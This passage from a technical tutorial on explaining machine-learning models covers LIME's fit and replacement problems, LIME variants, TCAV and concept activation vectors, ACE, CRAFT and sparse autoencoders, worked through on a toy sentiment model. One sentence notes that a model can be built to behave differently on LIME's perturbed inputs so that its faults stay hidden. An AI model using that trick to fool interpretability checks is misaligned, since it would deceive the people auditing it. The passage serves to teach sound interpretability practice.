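| When can a used feature get zero weight? | at certain widths | when its bin is central | when it matches its replacement |

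All three analyses leave out feature selection and the ridge penalty, which matters mainly when the kernel is very narrow.

### When the surrogate does not fit

Most models are not linear even near a single input, so LIME's weighted list of features can leave out much of what they do. The surrogate's *R*² and its error at that input help show how much it leaves out.

Neither is sufficient alone. *R*² is an average over all the copies. In the running example, the default sampler's surrogate had a decent *R*² but was off by 0.2 on the original text. *R*² can also be too high if the surrogate has many features and few copies with substantial weight, so it is better to fit on half the copies and compute *R*² on the rest. A low *R*² is less worrying if the model's output barely varied, since the errors may then be tiny in absolute terms.

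The surrogate's error at the input can be substantial even when the model is linear. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that, in the simplified tabular setting, this error generally does not shrink to zero no matter how many copies LIME draws. One reason is that LIME bins values, so a surrogate that receives only the bin "between 0 and 5" must give the same output for 0.1 and 4.9. If the error is larger than the biggest weight in the list, the list does not account for the prediction.

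A narrower kernel with more copies may improve the fit. Another remedy is to give the surrogate a feature for a combination of words. If the list for "not good film" had an entry for "not" and "good" together, it would reproduce the invented model exactly. But 100 words form 4,950 pairs, so somebody has to decide which pairs to include.

### LIME's conditions as rules for credit decisions

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, tested fidelity differently, by treating explanations as rules. They mainly studied how a lender can give truthful reasons for its decisions without revealing its whole model, and LIME was one of the methods they compared with their own. They trained a small set of if-then rules on each of three credit datasets: one from the credit-scoring company FICO, the German credit dataset, and a loan-approval dataset from Kaggle.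 An applicant who met all the conditions of any rule got a positive prediction, meaning a refusal.

Tabular LIME also produces conditions, such as "income below 5,000". Zhong and colleagues treated these conditions as rules, applied them to held-out applicants, and compared the results with the model's predictions. Among applicants the model would not refuse, the share who met conditions LIME had given as reasons for a refusal (the false-positive rate) was 19.78% on the FICO data, 15.71% on the German data and 3.33% on the loan data.

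Every other method that gave explanations necessarily had a rate of zero, because each repeated one of the model's own rules, sometimes with extra conditions. The comparison is also harsh on LIME, whose weights describe how much each condition shifts the output, not whether everyone who meets the listed conditions will get the same prediction. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they had to force LIME into the comparison.

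The test measures whether the conditions are sufficient for the decision, not whether LIME found the right columns. A list could name exactly the columns in the rule and still produce false positives because a bin edge differed from the model's threshold. But sufficiency matters in lending. Zhong and colleagues note that American law entitles rejected applicants to a specific explanation, and an applicant who reads "income below 5,000" will probably assume that others with such incomes were refused too. The result also counts against LIME because the models were simple enough to print in full.

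Anchors (2018), a later method by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, is better suited to this use because it searches directly for sufficient conditions, under which the model's prediction almost always stays the same.

### Deleted words and filled patches

LIME's altered copies of an input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's outputs on them may reflect the blanking as much as the missing content. Someone can exploit this to hide a model's faults by building it to behave differently on inputs that look like altered copies.

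For images, the effect of the replacement is easiest to see in a linear model. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that, with enough copies, a patch's weight is

Σ λᵤ (*x*ᵤ − *r*ᵤ)

The sum runs over the patch's pixels, λᵤ is the model's coefficient for pixel *u*, *x*ᵤ is the pixel's value and *r*ᵤ is the value that replaces it. A patch's weight therefore measures the effect of having the patch instead of its replacement. In one test on a handwritten digit, the model's coefficients were largest in the lower right corner, but the patch there had a weight of zero because both it and its replacement were entirely black.

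The LIME package fills a hidden patch with its average colour. If the model gives the same coefficient to every pixel in the patch, the differences from the average cancel out and the patch's weight is exactly zero. LIME would therefore miss a model's strong response to the brightness of each patch. To check for this, the user can repeat the explanation with several fills, such as the average colour, black and grey, and see which patches rank highly with all of them. If the rankings differ, the user has to decide which fill gives the right comparison for their question.

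LIME's weights also depend on where the boundaries between patches fall. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. With a black fill and a wide kernel, a patch that contains the whole shape gets a weight of 1. If the shape extends over *p* patches, each gets about 1/2^(*p*−1), so four patches get about 0.125 each, even if one contains only a small part of the shape. So an object can look unimportant because the segmentation divided it. Rerunning LIME with larger patches will show whether this has happened.

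These results are exact only for simple models. To test how well the linear formula works for real networks, Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME's top five patches with the five the formula predicts from a linear approximation of the network, which amounts to summing integrated gradients over each patch. They measured agreement as the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. On small photographs, agreement was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. On larger photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43 for three standard deep networks, compared with 0.05 for random choice. An agreement of 0.35 means that two or three of the five patches matched. For deep networks, the formula is a useful guide to what can go wrong but does not reliably predict individual explanations.

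Deleting words causes similar trouble, even for a simple classifier. As *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* describes, many text classifiers give each word in a document a number based on its frequency, then scale the numbers so that their squares sum to 1. In a text of 25 equally weighted words, each has the value 0.2. If LIME deletes all but four, the value of each remaining word rises to 0.5, so LIME is testing the classifier on values that the words don't have in the original text.

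Neural language models also depend on grammar and context, which deletion breaks. In *TT-XAI*, Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier that used discharge notes, often longer than 6,000 tokens, to predict whether kidney-stone patients would have a long hospital stay. They argue that, with notes like these, random deletion can produce incoherent text and explanations dominated by irrelevant words. They therefore let LIME delete only clinical terms and up to 512 automatically extracted key phrases.

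To compare this with ordinary LIME, they removed the top-ranked words step by step and tracked the model's predicted probability of a long stay. A lower area under this curve means the probability fell sooner, which suggests that the top-ranked words mattered to the prediction. The area was 0.668 for the restricted version and 0.742 for ordinary LIME. The improvement is modest and comes from only 20 patients, all of whom the model had classified correctly. The test also shares a weakness with LIME: both delete words, so the probability could fall because of the lost meaning or because of the broken text.

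Restricting the features may also hide the faults that people most need to find. LIME revealed that the newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting" and "Host" because it could delete those words. It could not have revealed this if a filter had kept only religious vocabulary as features.

Reading a few dozen of LIME's altered copies of an input can reveal whether they are unrealistic. Another simple check is to query the model on an empty text or a fully blanked photograph, because a confident prediction there shows that the model reacts to the blanking itself. A more systematic check is to train a small classifier to distinguish the copies from real inputs. If it succeeds easily, the explanation relies on the model's outputs for inputs it would never receive in use.

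### What the variants of LIME repair

Most variants of LIME change one stage of the procedure, so each repairs some of these problems and leaves the others.

DLIME, a deterministic version of LIME that Zafar and Khan introduced in 2019, fits the linear model to real rows of training data instead of random copies of the input. It divides the training data into clusters and uses the rows in the cluster closest to the input. The same input therefore always gets the same explanation, and there are no impossible combinations of values. However, the user needs the training data, and a small cluster may contain too few rows for a good fit. The explanation also depends on how the data was clustered, and repeating the run won't reveal this because the result will be the same each time.

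S-LIME, by Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), still uses random copies but adjusts how many it draws. As it selects features one by one, it tests whether the best candidate is ahead of the next by more than chance would explain, and draws more copies if it isn't. This directly addresses the unstable rankings described above, although two nearly equal features can require a very large number of queries. S-LIME makes the original explanation more repeatable but does not correct any distortion from the kernel width or the replacements.

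BayLIME (Zhao and colleagues, 2021) combines LIME's estimate with a prior estimate, which might come from another explanation method. Each weight becomes a weighted average of the two, and the prior counts for less as the number of copies grows. If the prior weight is 0.2 and counts as much as 100 copies, and LIME finds 0.05 from 300 copies, the result is about 0.09. Using a prior reduces the variation between runs and makes the kernel width matter less. But if the prior is wrong, every run will be wrong in the same direction, so agreement between runs is no longer good evidence that the explanation is right.

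GLIME, by Tan, Tian and Li (2023), addresses the waste in narrow kernels. With such a kernel, ordinary LIME draws many copies far from the input and then gives most of them almost no weight. GLIME can draw copies near the input and weight them equally. In the earlier example, the kernel halved a copy's weight for every patch removed. Removing each patch with a probability of one third and weighting all copies equally gives the same surrogate on average. All 1,000 copies then count fully, instead of being equivalent to 120 or five. This makes a local explanation practical, but the user still has to choose how local it should be.

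Other variants change the features or the replacements. Knab, Marton and Bartelt's DSEG-LIME (2024) uses a large pretrained segmentation model to produce patches that follow whole objects, so fewer objects are cut into pieces. The weights still depend on what fills the hidden patches, and the method can hide a model's reliance on part of an object if the segmentation doesn't separate that part.

In text, words can be replaced instead of deleted. Harbecke and Alt (2020) used a language model to propose likely replacements for a missing word. They applied this to a method that removes one word at a time, but LIME could generate its copies the same way, and the copies would then read like real sentences. However, a likely replacement often means much the same as the original. If the language model replaces "good" with "great", the score will hardly change and "good" will get a small weight,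 just as an image patch does when its fill resembles it. Each weight also depends on which words the language model tends to suggest.

| Variant | Main problem it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| DLIME | variation between runs, impossible rows | need for training data, dependence on clusters |
| S-LIME | unstable selection of features | kernel width, unrealistic copies |
| BayLIME | variation between runs, sensitivity to the kernel | errors in the prior |
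| GLIME | too few useful copies in a narrow kernel | choice of neighbourhood |
| DSEG-LIME | objects split between patches | choice of fill |
| Fluent rewrites | broken text | dependence on the suggested words |

S-LIME or more perturbed copies of the input may help when repeated runs of LIME disagree. Neither will help if the runs agree but the signs of the weights change with the kernel width, because random sampling doesn't cause that change.

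### Causes that the features cannot express

LIME's failures are hardest to notice when the true cause is not among the features. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Garreau and Mardaoui's formula shows what LIME might return for a simple version of that model, which scores a photograph by how much red exceeds blue on average. The default fill preserves each patch's average colour, so all copies get the same score and every weight is zero. With a grey fill, each patch gets a weight proportional to its size and the strength of its tint. The explanation would then highlight the largest brown areas, perhaps a wall or a coat, and a reader might conclude that the model had recognised old-fashioned clothes.

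The second result would pass most of the checks above. The weights would be the same for every seed and kernel width, the *R*² would be 1, and the error at the input would be zero, because this score is the sum of contributions from the patches. These checks can show that the weights are accurate for the chosen features, but not that the features are the right ones. The only sign of a problem would be that the two fills give different results.

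A more direct check is to change the suspected property. The user can remove the tint from the whole photograph, or add it to a modern one, and query the model again. If the "retro" score rises and falls with the tint, the user has found the cause and can add tone to the surrogate as a separate feature that can be turned on or off. This requires only query access, but the user must first suspect the property and then be able to edit it without changing anything else. Removing the stripes from a zebra is much harder than changing a photograph's tone, because the edited animal has to stay realistic for the model's response to be informative.

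## How to test a named concept in a network's activations

A LIME user would have to edit the stripes out of a photograph to learn how they affect a "zebra" output. TCAV leaves the photograph unchanged and calculates the effect of a small shift in the network's activations. TCAV needs examples of the concept, counterexamples, a layer of the network and inputs from the class.

### Collecting examples and counterexamples

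The examples should vary in everything except the concept. If every striped photograph shows fabric, the direction that TCAV finds will partly represent fabric, and no later step will separate stripes from fabric.

Kim and colleagues got their dumbbell result with 30 photographs per concept. In *FastCAV*, Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025) tested different numbers on three image networks and recommend at least 60.

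Random photographs are the usual counterexamples, but they work poorly for a subtle concept. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested features that dermatologists look for in skin lesions, using 70 images per feature. With random images as counterexamples, their classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% with images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature.

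For closely related concepts, Kim and colleagues suggest a relative CAV, which uses one concept's examples as the other's counterexamples. CAVs for brown hair and black hair, each trained against random photographs, would point in similar directions because both include hair. Training one against the other isolates the colour. With several textures, the counterexamples for "striped" can be a mix of dotted and meshed pictures. *ConEx* (2026), a method for concept-based heat maps, also draws its counterexamples from other concepts. A relative CAV compares a concept with the chosen alternatives, so its score can change if the user replaces "meshed" with another texture.

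### Choosing a layer and finding the direction

Different layers represent different concepts. Kim and colleagues found that linear classifiers could recognise colours from the activations of almost any layer, while accuracy for people and objects rose in later layers. Later layers also influence the output more directly. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers, because a concept can have a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next.

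The user records the activations *f*ₗ(*x*) at the chosen layer *l* for every example and counterexample. In an image network these form a grid, which TCAV flattens into one list. The last convolutional layer of ResNet50, a common image network, gives 100,352 numbers per picture.

The user then trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. It computes *w* · *a* + *b* for a list of activations *a* and answers "concept" if the result is positive. The boundary, where the result is zero, is a flat surface in activation space, and the weights *w* point at right angles to it, towards the concept's side. The CAV is this normal, scaled to length 1:

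*v* = *w* / ‖*w*‖

A classifier returns a direction even if the network doesn't represent the concept. With 120 pictures and 100,352 activations, it can separate almost any two groups perfectly, including two random ones, so only its accuracy on held-out pictures is informative. Kim and colleagues held back a test set one third the size of the training set.

Small samples can produce a CAV that points the wrong way. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) describes this risk with 216 training examples and 768 activations. Its remedy is to compress the activations to 64 numbers before training and to reverse the CAV if validation accuracy is below 50%. Reversal alone is risky, because a classifier that has learned nothing also falls below 50% about half the time.

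Another check is to sort new pictures by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" CAV, the top three showed pinstripes. The CAV apparently represented suits or ties as well as the people wearing them.

### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

For one input *x* and class *k*, the conceptual sensitivity (the output's rate of change along the CAV) is

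*S*(*x*) = lim (ε → 0) [*h*ₗ,ₖ(*f*ₗ(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*ₗ,ₖ(*f*ₗ(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*ₗ,ₖ(*f*ₗ(*x*)) · *v*

The last expression multiplies the gradient by the CAV entry by entry and adds the results, so the user needs no edited inputs. If *X*ₖ is the set of inputs from class *k*, the TCAV score is

TCAV = (number of *x* in *X*ₖ with *S*(*x*) > 0) / (number of *x* in *X*ₖ)

Kim and colleagues take the gradient of the logit, the class's score before the network converts scores into probabilities. If a concept raises the "zebra" logit but raises the "horse" logit more, its TCAV score for "zebra" would be high even though moving towards the concept makes the network less likely to answer "zebra".

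### "Not good film" inside the network

The invented sentiment model has only one hidden layer, so the user doesn't have to choose a layer. Its score is 0.5 + 0.4 *h*₁ − 0.6 *h*₂, so the gradient with respect to (*h*₁, *h*₂) is (0.4, −0.6) for every text. The user might test two concepts, praise and negated praise, and try two sets of counterexamples for negated praise.

| Concept examples | Counterexamples | CAV | Sensitivity |
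|---|---|---|---|
| praise: "good", "good film" | neutral: "film", empty text | (1, 0) | 0.4 |
| negated praise: "not good", "not good film" | plain praise: "good", "good film" | (0, 1) | −0.6 |
| negated praise: "not good", "not good film" | neutral: "film", empty text | (1, 1)/√2 | −0.14 |

Praise texts have activations (1, 0) and neutral ones (0, 0), so the boundary between them is at *h*₁ = 0.5 and its normal is (1, 0). The sensitivity is 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0 = 0.4. Negated praise has activations (1, 1). If it is compared with plain praise, only *h*₂ differs, and the sensitivity is −0.6. If it is compared with neutral text, both units differ, and the sensitivity is (0.4 − 0.6)/√2, or about −0.14.

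The TCAV scores are 1, 0 and 0 for any set of texts because the gradient never changes. The gradient is also constant at the last hidden layer of most classifiers, where only a weighted sum remains before the logit. Any single CAV there scores either 0 or 1, and only averaging the scores of several CAVs can give intermediate values.

LIME's coefficient for "good" approached −0.2 as its kernel narrowed. Deleting "good" from "not good film" changes both hidden units from 1 to 0. This removes both the 0.4 that praise adds and the 0.6 that negated praise subtracts, so the coefficient is 0.4 − 0.6. With the first two CAVs, the user can see these effects separately. The model counts "good" as praise in this text, but the penalty for negating it is larger.

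This advantage depends on choosing the right concepts. The third CAV points along the same line as the deletion, from (0, 0) to (1, 1). That line has length √2, and √2 × −0.14 is −0.2, so a user who tested only this CAV would reproduce LIME's result. A user who tested "negation" with texts such as "not film" would find nothing, because "not" affects the hidden units only when "good" is also present. A user who knows which texts to compare can also separate the two effects by querying the model. It scores "good film" at 0.9 and "film" at 0.5, which isolates the 0.4 effect. LIME's list misses this effect because its surrogate gives "good" a single weight.

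Conceptual sensitivity also doesn't show whether an input contains the concept. The text "film" has the same sensitivity to negated praise, −0.6, as "not good film". It measures how the model would respond to a shift in the concept's direction. Here no text could produce that shift, because *h*₂ would have to rise while *h*₁ stayed at zero.

### Testing a score against chance

Two sets of random photographs also yield a CAV, and that CAV has a TCAV score. To rule out such accidents, Kim and colleagues train the CAV many times, typically 500, each time against a new random set of counterexamples. A meaningless direction should raise the output about as often as it lowers it, so they test whether the mean score differs from 0.5. The statistic for *R* runs is

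*t* = (mean score − 0.5) / (*s*/√*R*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. They use a two-sided *t*-test and halve the usual significance threshold, a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses. In their zebra test, "dotted" had a high score at one layer, but the test rejected it.

A concept can pass the test without being important. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.2, a mean score of 0.53 is highly significant (*t* = 3.35), even though it is only 0.03 above the null value of 0.5. All the runs use the same concept examples, so the test cannot show whether another set of striped photographs would give the same result. A user who tries ten concepts at ten layers runs a hundred tests and needs a much stricter correction for multiple comparisons than someone who runs two.

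Nicolson and colleagues use a different baseline, the mean score of CAVs trained on random images at each layer. This baseline can differ from 0.5 because a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive.

### What counting signs leaves out

A concept's TCAV score depends on how consistently the concept raises the logit, not on how much. A concept that raises the logit slightly in every zebra photograph scores 1, while one that raises it strongly in 80% of them and lowers it slightly in the rest scores only 0.8. In the running example, sensitivities of −0.6 and −0.14 both lead to a score of 0. Kim and colleagues used only the signs of the sensitivities because the resulting share is easy to read, but they acknowledge that another measure could use the sizes.

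*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting signs also makes scores for weak concepts unstable. Suppose an input's true sensitivity is μ, and estimating the CAV from *N* examples adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ/√*N*. The chance that the estimated sensitivity is positive is then Φ(√*N* μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a weak concept with μ = 0.02σ, this chance is 58% with 100 examples and 98% with 10,000. For a neutral concept, with μ = 0, it stays at 50% even though more examples make the CAV more precise.

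Their α-TCAV replaces each input's yes-or-no value with a graded one. In the version they recommend, an input contributes Φ(*S*/τ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, *S* is the input's sensitivity, and τ is the standard deviation of *S* due to noise in the CAV. A sensitivity three standard deviations above zero contributes 0.999, and one a tenth of a standard deviation above zero contributes 0.54. If the user has no prior expectation about the sensitivity, Φ(*S*/τ) is the probability that its true value is positive. The class's score is the average of these contributions over its inputs.

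The graded vote reduces the instability but doesn't remove it. For an exactly neutral concept, one input's vote is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, however many examples the user collects, so its variance is one twelfth, compared with a quarter for the yes-or-no vote. The graded vote also doesn't measure the size of the effect, since a tiny sensitivity with an even smaller error gets a vote near 1. To show the size, the user has to report the average sensitivity as well.

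Schnoor and colleagues also object to dividing a fixed set of examples among many CAVs. Suppose one CAV trained on all the examples would give a positive sign with probability 0.98. Ten CAVs trained on a tenth of the examples each would be noisier, and on average only about 74% of them would give a positive sign. Schnoor and colleagues recommend training one CAV on all the examples and estimating its variability from its covariance (how its entries vary together).

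### What TCAV found in image networks and an eye-disease model

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. They found expected links, such as stripes with zebras and Siberian huskies with dogsleds, but also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". A race concept mattered for "ping-pong ball", which agreed with earlier work by Stock and Cissé. Neither network had been given labels for gender or race. The race concept's influence grew in layers closer to the output, while textures such as stripes already influenced predictions in earlier layers.

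These results suggested biases worth investigating, but only a separate experiment with captioned photographs let Kim and colleagues compare scores with an approximate right answer.

In the medical case, a model graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable eye disease that can cause blindness, from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (most advanced). Doctors base the grade on visible signs, including microaneurysms and scars from laser treatment, and different signs are prominent at different levels. Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts and discussed the results with a medical expert.

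For level 4, the TCAV scores agreed with the doctors' criteria. They were high for the relevant signs and low for one with no diagnostic value at that level. For level 1, the model departed from the criteria. A type of aneurysm labeled HMA had a relatively high score, although it is more typical of level 2. The model also often graded level 1 cases as level 2. The expert said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at level 1.

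The finding let her make a specific complaint about the model in her own terms, which a heat map of one retina might not have done. But the finding doesn't establish that HMA caused the grading errors. A high score for level 1 means a shift towards HMA raises the output for level 1, which on its own would make the correct grade more likely. Explaining the errors would require showing that the same shift raises the level 2 output more. The paper doesn't report this comparison or a corrected model.

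### Newer ways to compute a CAV

The direction that best separates two groups can differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, attribute the difference to "distractors", variation in the activations that is unrelated to the concept.

Suppose a concept raises one unit by 1 and doesn't change a second unit, while unrelated differences between pictures move both units by similar amounts, with a correlation of 0.8. The second unit helps a classifier estimate how much of the first unit's value is unrelated to the concept, so the best classifier subtracts it, with weights proportional to (1, −0.8). If a class's output depends only on the second unit, with a gradient of (0, 1), the concept has no effect on the class. But the classifier's CAV, scaled to unit length, gives a sensitivity of about −0.62 for every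 input.

Pahde and colleagues' alternative, PatternCAV, is the difference between two averages:

PatternCAV = mean activations of the examples − mean activations of the counterexamples

In the example, this vector is (1, 0), so the sensitivity is correctly zero. For a concept that varies by degree, such as brightness, each entry is the covariance between a unit's activation and the concept's label, divided by the label's variance.

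Pahde and colleagues tested concept activation vectors (CAVs) by adding known concepts to images and recording how the activations changed. At every convolutional layer of the VGG16 network, on all three datasets, PatternCAV was closer to the true change than a classifier's CAV was. They also generated pictures of birds in ten classes, each defined by one body part. A network had to use that part to identify the class, so the part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. PatternCAV gave the largest possible distance from 0.5 on all three networks, while classifier CAVs fell short on two.

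The bird test is weaker evidence than the first test. It measures only how far a score is from 0.5, so a score of 0 would count as perfect even though the part should raise the output. Every kind of CAV got a perfect result on the third network, ResNet18, but this may be due to the network's design. After its last block, ResNet18 only averages the activations and takes a weighted sum, so almost any direction scores 0 or 1.

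FastCAV, by Schmalwasser and colleagues, is even simpler. Its CAV points from the average activation across all examples and counterexamples to the average activation of the examples alone. The method's main advantage is speed. For one large vision network, computing a CAV took about 6 seconds, compared with about 300 using a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups. At that rate, 500 runs take 51 minutes instead of 42 hours.

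PatternCAV and FastCAV always point in the same direction. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, show that with *n*₁ counterexamples and *n*₂ examples

FastCAV = *n*₁/(*n*₁ + *n*₂) × PatternCAV

When the two groups are the same size, the FastCAV vector is half the PatternCAV vector. Multiplying a CAV by a positive number doesn't change the sign of any sensitivity, so the two give identical TCAV scores. For such groups, ridge regression with a large penalty approaches the same direction.

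Schmalwasser and colleagues show that an SVM gives the same direction as FastCAV under stronger assumptions: both groups are normally distributed with the same spread in every direction, and the layer has so many activations that nearly all examples help to fix the SVM's boundary. In their experiments, the cosine similarity between the two kinds of CAV averaged between 0.81 and 0.90, depending on the network. A similarity of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, which is enough to change the sign of a small sensitivity. Repeated FastCAVs also resembled each other more than repeated SVM CAVs did, partly because they share the same average for the concept.

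In the running example, the two methods can give different directions. Suppose the counterexamples for negated praise are half plain praise and half neutral text. An SVM that maximizes the gap between the groups still finds (0, 1), because *h*₂ alone separates them. The difference of averages is (1, 1) − (0.5, 0) = (0.5, 1), and the sensitivity weakens from −0.6 to about −0.36. PatternCAV includes some praise because "good" is more common among the examples than among the counterexamples. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes the same problem in image networks, and its remedy is to take examples and counterexamples from a single class. The equivalent here is to choose counterexamples that all contain "good", and both methods would then return (0, 1).

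An average-based CAV with well-matched counterexamples is a sensible default for TCAV, which needs the direction in which a concept moves the activations. For detecting whether an input contains a concept, however, Pahde and colleagues prefer a classifier's CAV, because it subtracts unrelated variation and so makes detection more accurate.

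## How to find concepts without naming them first

TCAV scores only the concepts a user supplies, so someone testing the invented sentiment model for "negation" could not have learned from it to try negated praise instead. In concept extraction, a program first finds groups or directions in a layer's activations, and people name them afterwards. Like TCAV, this requires access to the model's internals.

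### Clustering pieces of images

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which assembles TCAV's example sets automatically. They applied it to 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each class, ACE works as follows:

1. It takes 50 photographs of the class and cuts each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. Small segments can capture textures, and large ones can capture parts or whole objects. This gives 7,250 segments.
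2. It resizes each segment to the network's input size, fills the area outside the segment with grey, and records the activations at a late layer.
3. It groups segments with similar activations by *k*-means, which assigns each segment to the nearest of *k* centres, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats. Ghorbani and colleagues used 25 clusters and kept the 40 segments nearest each centre.
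4. It drops clusters that are very small or come from only a few photographs, such as grass that appears in one picture of a police van.
5. It treats each remaining cluster as a set of concept examples and computes its TCAV score for the class.

For the "basketball" class, the most important concept was the players' jerseys. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photographs and found a jersey in 48. A TCAV user might well have tested the ball and not thought of jerseys.

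ACE returns groups of segments without names, so people have to name them. Ghorbani and colleagues showed 30 people sets of six segments, one of which came from a different concept. The participants picked out the odd one 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that humans had labelled. They agreed less when asked to describe a concept in one word, and on average 56% chose the most common word or a synonym. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". That difference could matter to someone trying to predict when the model will fail.

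The user has to choose the photographs, the segment sizes, the layer and the number of clusters. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, keeps ACE's three segment sizes but defaults to a different layer and 10 clusters. Too few clusters can merge separate concepts, and too many can split one. In one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network represents them differently or whether they should count as one. ACE finds only concepts that occur as groups of pixels, so the sepia tone of a whole photograph would appear at best as several clusters of brownish segments.

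### Factorising the activations

ACE puts each segment in exactly one cluster, even if the segment shows both a wheel and a road. Matrix factorisation allows a piece of an image to contain several concepts in different amounts. Zhang and colleagues applied it to concept extraction in 2020, and *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea further.

CRAFT starts with images that the model assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, because using only correct cases could hide the reasons for errors. It takes crops of these images instead of segments. Many networks are trained on crops, so a crop is a more ordinary input for them than a segment surrounded by grey.

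The activations of *n* crops form a table *A* with a row for each crop and a column for each unit. CRAFT requires these numbers to be zero or positive, which is true of any layer that ends by replacing negative values with zero (a ReLU). It then looks for two smaller tables, *U* and *W*, that minimise

½ ‖*A* − *UW*ᵀ‖², with no negative entries in *U* or *W*

Each of the *r* columns of *W* is a direction in activation space, and each row of *U* gives the amounts of those directions in one crop. Because the amounts can't be negative, CRAFT describes every crop as a sum of concepts, with none subtracted. For a new photograph, it keeps *W* fixed and solves for the amounts.

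More than one factorisation can fit the same activations. In the running example, "good film" has activations (1, 0) and "not good film" has (1, 1). The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce these activations exactly, and so do (1, 0) and (1, 1). "Not good film" contains one unit of each direction in the first pair, but only one unit of (1, 1) in the second. The formula gives no basis for choosing between these descriptions. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that solutions may not be unique, although their own results varied little between runs.

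To measure importance, CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network. After many repetitions it estimates the total Sobol index of each concept, a measure from sensitivity analysis:

*S*ᵢ = average variance of the output when only concept *i*'s multiplier varies / variance of the output when all of them vary

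The index averages over the possible values of the other multipliers, so it includes effects that concept *i* has only in combination with others. It also covers large changes in a concept, while TCAV's derivative describes very small ones. Fel and colleagues prefer the index partly because gradients in deep networks are noisy, especially at layers far from the output.

Sobol indices have no sign. With the first factorisation, the two directions contribute 0.4 and −0.6 to the score of "not good film". Because the sentiment model is linear in its hidden units, the indices are proportional to the squares of these contributions, which makes them 0.31 and 0.69. They correctly rank the penalty above the praise but don't show that one lowers the score and the other raises it. With the second factorisation, a single direction has an index of 1. TCAV keeps only the sign. A user of CRAFT can recover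 the sign by setting one concept's amount to zero and seeing whether the output rises or falls.

People name a direction by looking at the image crops where it is strongest. If those crops seem to mix several things, CRAFT can split the concept into sub-concepts by taking the top 10% of the crops and factorising their activations again at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have blended the concepts. Fel and colleagues showed people a crop and asked whether it fitted better with the original group or the sub-concept's group. Both the 36 machine-learning experts and the 37 laypeople chose the sub-concept about three-quarters of the time.

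CRAFT can also draw a heat map for each concept. When a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", the two most influential concepts looked like dirt and ski pants, both common in photographs of people shovelling. An ordinary heat map could have marked the ground and the astronaut's legs without suggesting which concepts the network associated with them. But the names "dirt" and "ski pants" are still human interpretations of a set of crops, and Fel and colleagues warn that some concepts are hard to label and that labelling can lead to confirmation bias.

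The number of directions, *r*, is another choice with no firm rule. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) say in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that earlier work on automatic extraction set *r* arbitrarily.

### Learning a large dictionary

A few directions may be enough for photographs of chainsaws, but a language model handles far more subjects. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary with more directions than the layer has units and uses only a few of them for any one input. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) gives the usual dictionary size as twice to over 100 times the number of units.

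The user first runs the model on a large, varied collection of inputs and stores one layer's activations. The SAE is a small separate network that learns to compress and rebuild them. In its basic form, it turns activations *a* into feature values *z*, and then into a reconstruction *â*:

*z* = ReLU(*W*ₑ*a* + *b*ₑ)

*â* = *W*_d *z* + *b*_d

Training adjusts the two matrices *W*ₑ and *W*_d and the two offsets *b*ₑ and *b*_d to minimise the average of

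‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its value, which pushes most values to zero. Each column of *W*_d is one feature's direction. The columns normally have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the values smaller. Some newer designs enforce sparsity differently, such as the TopK SAE, which keeps the *k* largest values and sets the others to zero. In every design, the user chooses the layer, the training data, the size of the dictionary and the degree of sparsity.

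The basic loss depends only on the activations, so training an SAE can favour a description that is shorter but less useful for explaining the output. In the running example, with directions scaled to length 1, the first factorisation describes "not good film" with two features of value 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. The second uses one feature of value √2, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The penalty for "good film" is the same in both, so the second has the lower total. Its feature for "not good film" combines the 0.4 for praise with the −0.6 for negating it, so the user sees only the net effect.

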